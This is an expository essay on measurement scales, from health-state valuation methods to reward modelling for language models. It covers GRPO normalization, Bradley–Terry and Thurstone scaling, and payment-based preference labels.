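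Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997), in *The comparability and reliability of five health-state valuation methods*, had 104 students value the same 13 states of health by these three methods and by willingness to pay. They described each state by its level of problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The scale for the first three methods ran from the worst to the best imaginable health, while the scale for willingness to pay ran from giving up a whole monthly budget to giving up none. The rating scale looked like a thermometer, and they told the students to place the states on it so that the distances between them matched the differences in preference.

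The table gives the mean values, out of 100, of three of the states. Someone in the mild state has some problems with usual activities and no other problems. Someone in the middle state also has severe problems with mobility and some with self-care. Someone in the severe state has severe problems with everything except anxiety, which is moderate. The last two rows give the steps between these states.

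| | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95.6 | 92.6 | 73.4 | 86.8 |
| Middle | 79.2 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 65.3 |
| Severe | 34.4 | 27.8 | 10.7 | 45.6 |
| Severe to middle | 44.8 | 45.3 | 30.5 | 19.7 |
| Middle to mild | 16.4 | 19.5 | 32.2 | 21.5 |

All four methods put the states in the same order. But on the standard gamble, the improvement from severe to middle is 2.7 times as large as the improvement from middle to mild, while on the rating scale the first improvement is slightly smaller than the second. A different zero or unit can't explain this, because neither changes the ratio of two differences. The gamble and the rating scale therefore can't both be interval scales of the same quantity.

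Across all 13 states, a single curve predicted 96% of the variation in the mean ratings from the mean gamble values. So researchers can convert one into the other fairly well, much as psychologists can convert category ratings of loudness into magnitude estimates. But the curve doesn't show whether it is the ratings or the gamble values that have equal steps.

Individual students' answers were much less predictable than the averages. Students who valued a given state more highly than their classmates in the gamble tended to do the same in the time trade-off, with an overall correlation of 0.69. The correlation for every other pair of methods was between 0.15 and 0.25. Random error lowers these figures, but they are still a poor basis for converting one person's rating into that person's utility.

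In *Disease severity-based evaluation of utility weights for lung cancer-related health states*, 515 South Korean adults valued six conditions using a visual analogue scale and a standard gamble. The mean rankings were identical, but every condition got a higher value from the gamble, by 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stage IV cancer got 0.31 from the gamble and 0.09 from the visual scale.

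### Why the methods disagree

In the best-known failure of expected utility, people violate the independence axiom. In an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities fit both preferences.

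Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility both to predict choices and to prescribe them, and Allais's example is a problem for both uses. Someone who thinks these people are making a mistake may want to correct their answers before using them. But accepting that it is reasonable to give certainty extra weight means giving up independence, and then 0.7 is no longer a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The standard gamble is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it always compares a gamble with an outcome that is guaranteed.

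Prospect theory offers two explanations. People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, so a 10% risk of the worst outcome may feel like more than 10%. And people tend to mind a loss more than they welcome a gain of the same size. Suppose the rater in the burn example treats the vague answer as a starting point, so that the dangerous answer is a loss, and counts losses twice. If *v* is the value of the vague answer, the gamble is acceptable at 70% when

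0.7 × (1 − *v*) = 2 × 0.3 × *v*,

which gives *v* = 0.54. That is close to the 5 out of 10 on the form. The rater's choice is the same as before, and only the theory used to interpret it has changed.

When Suppes and his colleagues Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel ran gambling experiments in the 1950s, they needed an event that people treated as a 50–50 chance, but their subjects cared whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the experimenters eventually used a die with one of two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, on each face.

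A time trade-off avoids probabilities but assumes that every year counts equally. If people care less about distant years, seven healthy years may have more than 70% of the value of ten, and the method gives a weight that is too low. Loss aversion raises the weight, because people who see the years they give up as a loss give up fewer. The method also assumes that a person who would give up three years out of ten would give up six out of twenty. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence for this as mixed.

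Ratings involve neither risk nor time, but raters don't have to give anything up, so nothing fixes the size of a point. People may also avoid the ends of a scale or spread their answers over it, whatever they are rating. This could explain why students in Krabbe and colleagues' study rated a minor health problem at 73 out of 100, even though they would accept only about a 4% risk of the worst imaginable health to get rid of it.

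In *QALYs without bias?* (2019), Lipman, Brouwer and Attema tried to remove the suspected biases. They asked 99 students to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and measured each student's loss aversion, weighting of probabilities and valuation of additional years. The typical student counted losses about twice as heavily as gains. Before correction, the mean weights for three health states were 0.09 to 0.13 higher with the standard gamble than with the time trade-off. After correction, the differences were 0.01 to 0.04 and no longer statistically significant.

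Agreement between two methods with different biases is some evidence that both measure the same quantity. But the agreement depended on using the students' measured curves. When Lipman and colleagues used standard formulas for the students' attitudes instead, gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained between the two methods. The corrections also assumed that everyone took the impaired state as the starting point. They lowered the weight of the mildest state from 0.75 in the gamble and 0.67 in the time trade-off to about 0.5, further from the official Dutch value of 0.876. The students' youth may explain part of the difference from the official value.

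Correcting a bias also assumes that there is a true value to correct towards. Salomon and Murray proposed estimating "pure" values of health by fitting assumed curves to data from four methods at once. Nord, Menzel and Richardson (2006), in *Multi‐method approach to valuing health states*, replied that pure judgments of health are only ordinal and that the estimates merely look cardinal. They argued that if the judgments were cardinal, people could state them directly and nobody would need the indirect method. That doesn't follow, because conjoint measurement can recover intervals that nobody has stated. But their main objection stands unless the data could have contradicted the assumed curves, because a curve chosen in advance can create intervals that aren't in the judgments.

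### Paying for the difference

Money seems to be a simpler measure. If someone would pay $10 to replace a dangerous answer with a vague one and $5 to replace the vague one with a full answer, the first improvement seems twice as large as the second. Suppes and Winet suggested measuring differences in preference this way, and also by how much work a person would do for each replacement.

Measuring how much someone values an outcome by what they would pay for it assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each dollar matters as much as the last. Krabbe and colleagues asked their students to imagine a monthly budget of 700 guilders after fixed costs, and to say how much of it they would give up permanently to be healthy again. Suppose a student would pay 350 guilders to be cured of one illness and 525 to be cured of another. The second payment is one and a half times the first, but if each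 halving of the budget is an equal sacrifice, it is twice the sacrifice, because it halves the budget twice, to 175 guilders.

Baccelli and Mongin also point out that using money to measure value turns each option into a pair, such as an illness and a sum, and that the person must rank the sums in the same way whatever the illness. Someone who is bedridden may have less use for money to travel and more for money to hire help. The person's preferences must also be fine enough that some exact sum makes up for each difference between outcomes.

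How much someone will pay also depends on their wealth. A student with 700 guilders to spend can't offer 2,000, however bad the illness, and the same student might offer more after finding a job without caring any more about health. A guilder therefore doesn't represent the same amount of value at different levels of wealth, even for one person.

People don't have to pay the sums they name in hypothetical questions, so their answers may not show what they would really pay. They often name about the same sum for a small benefit as for a large one, which economists call insensitivity to scope. Krabbe and colleagues saw signs of this. Some students would give up almost the whole budget to escape even a moderately bad state, leaving little more to offer for a terrible one. Others offered little until the states became very severe. For the two pairs of states that differed least, students failed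 to put a higher value on the clearly better state about half the time, compared with 12.5% of the time on the rating scale.

Willingness to pay was also the least reliable of the four methods. Differences between the states accounted for 49% of the variation in the students' answers, compared with 77% for the rating scale. Krabbe and colleagues suggested that the method may work only for real purchases. The rating scale's higher figure shows that the students agreed with one another and used the scale consistently, but they could have done so even if equal steps on the scale did not represent equal differences in value.

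### What one person's number needs

Any answer between 0% and 100% in a single standard gamble produces a utility, so testing the measurement requires another gamble whose result the earlier ones predict. Suppose the rater's answers give the vague answer about burns a utility of 0.7 and a correct but brief one a utility of 0.9. The rater should then value the vague answer as much as a gamble with a 78% chance of the brief answer and a 22% chance of the dangerous one, because 0.78 × 0.9 is about 0.7. A rater who instead requires a 90% chance of the brief answer has no consistent utilities for these answers. If the predictions hold across many such gambles, the utilities have a definite meaning as a summary of which risks this person would take.

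A claim about strength of preference needs evidence other than choices between gambles. In *Comparing increments in utility of health*, for example, people rank two gains in health that start from different levels, which compares the gaps directly. The rater could compare gaps between AI answers by finding one that is halfway in quality between the dangerous answer and the full one. If strength of preference and utility are the same scale, the rater will be indifferent between that answer and a 50–50 gamble on the other two, and the same must hold for every other halfway point. Bouyssou and Vansnick's *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque* gives the exact conditions under which the two scales differ only in their zero and unit.

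Measurements in years and in dollars have to be checked separately. A researcher can repeat a time trade-off over five years and over twenty, or ask about the same improvement at two levels of income, and see whether the ratios between the gaps stay the same. If they do, the person's values have an interval scale over the range tested. But the 0 and the 1 are still arbitrary, so a step of 0.3 may not matter as much to one rater as to another.

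## Which uses of a reward need more than an order?

Some uses of a score work even if its steps are unequal. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. Recoding four answers' scores from 1, 2, 4 and 5 to 1, 2, 3 and 100 doesn't change which answer the user gets. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), developers who select answers this way need to know the reward only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any recoding that keeps the order.

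The reward model still has to order the answers correctly. A larger *n* raises the chance that the language model writes a strong answer, but also that it writes a weak one that the reward model overrates.

### Expected reward

Training usually aims for the highest expected reward. Suppose a good answer earns 10, a mediocre one 5 and a bad one 0. A policy (a rule for how often to give each answer) that gives good answers 60% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time has an expected reward of 6, so it beats a policy that always gives the mediocre answer and earns 5. If we raise the mediocre answer's reward to 7, the three answers stay in the same order, but the policy that always gives the mediocre answer now wins by 7 to 6. Expected reward therefore needs an interval scale, as expected utility does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

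Unequal steps would do no harm if the model could give the good answer every time, because that policy is best under every recoding that keeps the order. But a model often can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, study models that may decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward of answering is

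*q* − λ(1 − *q*),

which is above zero when *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. With λ = 9, it should answer only above 90%. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so the order can't show how cautious the model should be.

Developers often train a model to maximize expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times how far the model has moved from the original. Multiplying every reward by ten then has the same effect as dividing β by ten, and the trained model ends up further from the original. The unit of an interval scale is arbitrary, so β has to suit the unit the developer chooses.

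The gaps between rewards also affect how fast a model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model is likely to write. A thousandfold drop in the variance of the rewards raises their lower bound on training time tenfold. A reward model that ranks answers less accurately but puts wider gaps between their scores can therefore train a language model faster.

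### Changes that leave the best policy the same

An AI agent that takes many steps can earn a reward at each one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to these rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In the paper's setting, an agent in state *s* takes action *a*, moves to a new state *s′* with some probability, and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ below 1.

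Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant is safe. So is moving reward between the possible results of an action, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Another safe change, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Over a whole run these additions cancel out, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. If we ignore discounting, an agent might gain two points for opening the right file and lose two for closing it, so it can't profit from opening and closing the file repeatedly.

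The full set of safe changes is larger. A new reward *R*₂ keeps the same best actions exactly when we can assign each state *s* a value Ψ(*s*) such that the expected value of *R*₂ + γΨ(*s′*) equals Ψ(*s*) for the actions that were best before and is less than Ψ(*s*) for all others.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best, even though an interval scale allows it. Suppose an agent loses one point for each step it takes to finish a task. If we add two points per step, it gains one point per step instead, and its best policy is never to finish. The constant doesn't change the best policy when every run has the same number of steps, or when each answer gets a single reward.

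Skalse and colleagues also asked which kinds of data, in unlimited supply, would identify the reward well enough to find the best policy. Demonstrations by an agent that already acts optimally are enough, because every reward that fits them makes the same actions best. Choices between lotteries over runs are also enough, because they determine the reward up to a positive multiple and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, apart from rewards for steps that can't occur.

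Error-free comparisons between runs are not enough for choosing between actions with uncertain results. In some environments, any change to the reward values that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero fits these comparisons equally well. Comparisons with errors can reveal more if people make fewer errors when the runs differ more in reward, and if the error rate follows a known formula.

These results assume that the agent will act in the environment where the developer learned the reward. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 for these states have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so the best policy is the same under both. If the action always leads to the first state once the agent is deployed, it earns 0 under one reward and 10 under the other.

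### Goals as sums of rewards

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, determined exactly what this assumes. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything that the agent observes and does. These preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, adding a step *t* before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(*t*), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. If all five hold, and only then, the utility of *t* followed by a history *h* is

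*u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step. The empty history has a utility of 0, and the only admissible transformation of *r* is multiplication by a positive constant. So these rewards are on a ratio scale, which is why adding two points per step could change the best policy.

Some ordinary goals violate the axioms. Suppose a designer wants the most helpful assistant that harms users in at most 1% of conversations. Assistant A scores 8 for helpfulness and harms users in 1% of conversations, while B scores 5 and harms none, so the designer prefers A. Then suppose half of all conversations go to assistant C, which scores 9 and harms users in 2%. Combining A with C gives a harm rate of 1.5%, which is over the limit, while combining B with C gives 1%, which is within it. The designer now prefers the combination with B, and this reversal violates independence.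 Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

A goal can also depend on more than the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, an assistant may use British or American spelling as long as it is consistent. If all-British and all-American documents both get the highest total reward, the two spellings must get the same reward at each step, so mixed documents get that total too. A reward that also depends on the earlier spelling solves this.

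*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis also rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who thinks no amount of politeness could make up for any risk of injury can't express this with a single reward.

In response to evidence that humans are irrational, Bowling and colleagues argue that having a goal is different from how people behave in pursuing it. This argument helps less when developers estimate the reward from people's judgments, because inconsistencies in those judgments then affect the reward itself.

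### Dividing by the spread

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the training procedure converts each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Here are two groups of four answers, with a different prompt for each group.

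| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. The sizes of the gaps between answers to the same prompt still matter, since rewards of 1, 2 and 5 give different advantages from rewards of 1, 4 and 5. But the division gives every prompt its own unit, so the training signals for two prompts can be identical even if the best answer to one fixes a comma and the best answer to the other prevents an overdose. This helps if an AI judge uses the whole scale for some prompts and only a small part for others. If a point means the same on every prompt, the division discards information about which prompts matter most.

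Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because nearly all answers to them get the same reward. Their version, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. The best answers in the table then have advantages of 0.75 and 3, so the overdose counts four times as much as the comma. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, uses the same formula.

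*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes exactly what the division does when rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the division, training maximizes the probability *p* of a right answer, averaged over prompts. With it, and with large groups, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p*. A rise from 0% to 10% then counts about three times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, whereas without the division the two count equally.

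This mattered in practice when He and colleagues tried to train one model to follow whatever accuracy target the user sets, with larger penalties for wrong answers at higher targets. Most groups contained at most two different rewards, and in a group with two, the division removes the size of the gap between them. A model trained with GRPO behaved almost the same at every target. After they dropped the division, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable, so dropping the division may not explain the whole improvement.

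Another option is to keep the division but use the same divisor for every group in a batch. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's own mean, then divides by the spread across the whole batch of prompts. This keeps the four-to-one ratio between the overdose and the comma if both prompts are in the same batch.

Dropping the division by group spread doesn't always help. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls but didn't reliably learn the format. Their method divides each reward by its own spread before adding them, so an answer that satisfies both criteria gets a larger advantage than an answer that satisfies only one. But the unit for each criterion still changes from prompt to prompt. *Many Right Answers, One Training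 Example* (2026), on recommending products, shows that dividing by group spread can give one person's vote as much weight as the votes of forty people. In its experiments with a small model, however, the division improved results.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also discards the sizes of the gaps within each group. The best answer gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. On tasks such as summarization, this method achieved higher rewards than GRPO, and AI judges preferred its results at most stages of training. This suggests that the order of the reward model's scores was more reliable than the gaps between them.

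Training on ranks still makes an assumption about steps, because it treats the steps between neighboring ranks as equal. Suppose a group contains one attempt to answer a question and one refusal. The attempt ranks higher than the refusal if it is right and lower if it is wrong, so on average its advantage is positive whenever it has a better than 50% chance of being right, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer would do.

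### Floors and ceilings

A bounded scale can lose information before training begins. Suppose one answer insults the user and another recommends a fatal dose, and both get the lowest score, 1 out of 10. No later calculation can recover the difference from those scores. If an update turns ten insulting answers into dangerous ones and raises one other answer's score by a point, the average reward goes up.

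Scores can also fail to separate people at the top of a scale. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test so easy that about a quarter of the examinees answered every question correctly. Neither of two scoring models could separate those examinees, because their answers were identical.

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same score. *QUEST* (2026), which trains AI agents to write research reports, first had a judge score each report against a list of criteria, and about half the scores were close to the maximum. Comparisons can also produce nearly identical scores if the opponent is too strong. When *QUEST* then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model, its own model lost nearly every time, so almost all the scores were zero.

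*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related problem with a judge that had been very accurate on a fixed set of answers. Late in training, this judge gave nearly the same high score to every answer in each of the eight groups examined. A smaller judge with more varied scores trained a better model, as expected from Razin and colleagues' theory.

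Developers can stretch the scale near the top if the scores still differ. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) uses a formula that makes going from 0.9 to 0.95 worth about twelve times as much as going from 0.1 to 0.15, ignoring a small smoothing constant. The stated reason is that improvements become harder near the maximum, but a harder improvement isn't necessarily more valuable to the user.

### What each use requires

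Best-of-*n* always returns an answer, even if all *n* are dangerous. A developer can prevent this with an acceptance threshold, such as rejecting every answer that scores below 4. A threshold requires a fixed standard but not equal steps between scores, so recoding the scores is harmless if it keeps their order and the threshold is recoded in the same way.

| Use | What the score must provide |
|---|---|
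| Best-of-*n* for one prompt | The correct order of the answers, at least at the top |
| Maximizing expected reward | An interval scale with the same unit on every prompt; also a meaningful zero if rewards add up over runs of different lengths |
| Acceptance threshold | An order and a fixed standard that applies to every prompt |
| Comparing averages | An interval scale with the same unit for all the scores in the averages |

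## Do pairwise comparisons avoid the assumption of equal steps?

Maximizing expected reward requires an interval scale with the same unit for all prompts. Yet most developers derive their rewards from comparisons, which involve no assumption about the size of any step. Developers introduce that assumption later, through the formula they use to turn many comparisons into scores.

### Turning votes into distances

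In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offense in every possible pair from a list of 19. He wrote that if 90% of the judges think crime A is worse than crime B, but only 55% think B is worse than C, then A and B are much further apart in seriousness than B and C.

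In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, from the same year, Thurstone gave the formula behind this reasoning. As in the ordered probit model of ratings, an item's perceived quality varies around its position on the scale, *S*, with a standard deviation σ. In each comparison, the judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If perceived quality has a normal distribution, then

*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>12</sub> √(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>).

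Here ρ is the correlation between the two perceptions, which is positive if, for example, a judge in a generous mood overrates both items. The number *x*<sub>12</sub> is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to item 1's share of the votes. In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, every item has the same σ and ρ is zero, so the gap is proportional to *x*<sub>12</sub>.

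The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. If two items have scores *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the probability that the first wins is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>))),

and solving for the gap gives

*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

A 73% win rate therefore means a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and an 88% win rate means a gap of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The table compares these gaps with those from Case V, rescaled so that a 73% win rate also gives 1.

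| Win rate | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. They differ most when the vote is nearly unanimous, and it takes hundreds of votes on a pair to tell a 99% win rate from a 99.9% one.

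Both models make predictions that can fail. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, both odds are 2.7 to 1, so A should beat C at 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. Case V predicts 89%. If A beats C only 75% of the time, no set of scores in either model fits all three results.

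Thurstone ran a check of this kind on his crimes, after estimating a separate σ for each. His scale implied that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did, though for a few pairs the prediction was off by 8 or 9 percentage points. The statistician Ralph Bradley, who published the other model with Milton Terry in 1952, found that it usually fit his data on food and consumer products. Bradley (1982) noted in *Paired Comparisons* that when the model didn't fit, one product often had a characteristic the others lacked, which swayed the judges whenever that product appeared. A refusal among ordinary answers might sway judges in the same way.

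### Inconsistency as the ruler

Suppose one answer is edited only to fix an obvious spelling error, and another is edited to remove dangerously wrong medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that nearly everyone will prefer the edited version in both cases. If both edited versions win 98% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both edits the same score increase, 3.9.

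This happens because both models measure distance by inconsistency. Two answers are close together if judges often disagree about them or change their minds, and far apart if they rarely do. The gap can therefore be large for a change that everybody notices but hardly anybody cares about, and zero for an important choice that divides the judges evenly.

The size of the unit also depends on who is judging. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows from assuming that each answer has one true value, that each labeler adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between a labeler's biases for two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair and every prompt. If a developer hires more careful labelers, whose biases are half as large, an answer that used to beat another 73% of the time now wins 88% of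 the time. Its lead in score doubles from 1 to 2, even though neither answer has changed.

Some answers are also harder to judge than others. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes three samples of handwriting, A, B and C, each 1.5 times as hard to judge as the one before. If A's σ is 1, B's is 1.5 and C's is 2.25. Suppose B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B. In both comparisons the better sample gets 71% of the votes, so anyone who assumes a constant σ will conclude that the steps are equal. Equal steps can also look unequal. An improvement to a long legal analysis may look smaller than an equally large improvement to a short answer about burns, because labelers find the legal analysis harder to judge. Thurstone warned against assuming equal values of σ without an experimental test.

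Even if the model fits the votes perfectly, we still have to choose a scale, as we did with the thresholds for ratings. In the original version of the Bradley–Terry model, each item has a positive worth π, and the first item wins with probability π<sub>1</sub>/(π<sub>1</sub> + π<sub>2</sub>). The scores *r* are the logarithms of these worths. If C has a worth of 1, B has 2.7 and A has 7.3, the scores are 0, 1 and 2. If we average the scores, a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time ties with one that always gives B. If we average the worths, the mixed policy comes out ahead, with 4.2 against 2.7. Developers use the logarithms, but votes on these pairs can't show that this is the right choice, however many there are.

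Stevens called the use of variability to equalize units "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", the rope being the assumption of a normal distribution. He thought this assumption could not be tested, but Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, replied that data can contradict it. They worked this out in detail for a related method in which judges sort items into ordered categories. One can always stretch the scale until the judgments of one item look normal, but the same stretching must also work for every other item, and it may not. They also showed that with no restriction on the shape of the distributions, every set of data fits and only the order of the category boundaries is left, so Stevens was right that the intervals come from the assumption.

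### One vote per pair

All of this requires knowing the win rates. That is realistic on Chatbot Arena, where the items are whole models and visitors made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 of them, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward model training data, the items are individual answers, and each answer typically appears in only one comparison. One vote can't distinguish a win rate of 55% from one of 99%. Taken alone, it fits best with an infinitely large gap between the two answers, because an item that has never lost has no finite Bradley–Terry score.

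The reward model addresses this by pooling comparisons across similar answers. It calculates each score from features of the text, so answers with similar features get similar scores, and the gap between two answers depends on how consistently labelers chose between other, comparable pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves that, if the true reward varies smoothly with these features, the predicted win rates become accurate as the amount of data grows. This justifies estimating the gaps from sparse data, but the gaps are still measured by how consistently labelers choose.

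### What comparisons on single prompts leave open

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine how to trade off one prompt against another, no matter how many are collected. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, with model A giving the better answer about burns and model B the better answer about tax. One developer cares more about the burns and prefers A, while another cares more about the tax and prefers B. They agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they would label every such comparison identically. A training method that uses only these labels must choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the model they like less.

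Adding gambles between answers to the same prompt wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the two developers agree on those gambles too. Counting wins wouldn't help either, because it gives a corrected medical error the same weight as a corrected typo.

A further theorem describes what would be enough. If the developer's preferences between policies satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for giving answer *y* to prompt *x* represents them by its expected value. Another reward *r*′ represents the same preferences exactly when

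*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *a* *r*(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*),

where *a* is a positive number and *b*(*x*) can be different for each prompt. The constants *b*(*x*) are harmless because every policy has to give some answer to every prompt. If we add 50 to the reward for every answer about tax, all policies gain the same amount. But *a* must be the same everywhere. If we multiply only the tax rewards by ten, a developer's first choice may change from A to B. GRPO's division by each prompt's spread breaks this rule.

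The theorem assumes the labels contain no errors. When labelers are inconsistent, however, the Bradley–Terry model supplies a common unit, which determines a choice between A and B. That choice matches the developer's only if labelers are equally inconsistent about equally valuable improvements, whether the prompt is about burns or tax.

The theorem is also about the worst case. It rules out a method that finds the best model for every possible developer and every set of available models, but a method may still do well for the developers and models that exist. If one model is better than the others on every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. A developer who already knows that medical questions matter more can give them extra weight without asking labelers for numbers.

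Trade-offs between prompts do seem common in training, though. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the prompts ended up higher than at the start.

### Asking what the better answer is worth

To solve this, Whitfill and Slocum ask labelers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They then train the model so that the gap in reward matches the payment. They prove that, with enough data, this always finds the developer's favorite among the available models if the payments are accurate and each extra dollar matters as much as the last.

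Five labelers provided over 25,000 of these judgments on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers reported that stating a payment took only 6 to 10% longer than comparing alone. In one pair with a high payment, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low payment, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the better one was more formal.

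The payments were hypothetical. Several labelers judged a small set of the same pairs, and they agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying the reward by a constant makes no difference. But their theorem allows one constant for the whole reward, not a different one for each labeler. If one labeler got more of the important pairs, the division shrinks gaps that should be large.

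They ran three experiments. The first used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which policy was better overall. The labeler also compared the two answers to each prompt and stated a payment. Training on the payments favored the policy that the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, while DPO, using only the comparisons, did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the payments led to a correct choice 91.7% of the time and the comparisons 33.3%. (Some cases count as correct for both, because the labeler was indifferent.)

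This is good evidence that people can report something about the strength of their preferences that a comparison misses, because the reward is meant to predict the labelers' verdicts on whole policies. The two methods chose the same policy in 353 of the 401 cases, which gives an idea of how often the missing information matters.

The second experiment replaced the labelers with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Training the language model Mistral-7B on the exact gaps between scores produced a 50% higher average reward than training it on which answer had the higher score. This shows how valuable correct gaps would be, but not whether people's payments give correct gaps.

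In the third, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same small model on the real payments. The first four rows of the table show how often the trained model favored the labeler's preferred answer on new pairs. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that counts wins against GPT-4.

| | Comparisons only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
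| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

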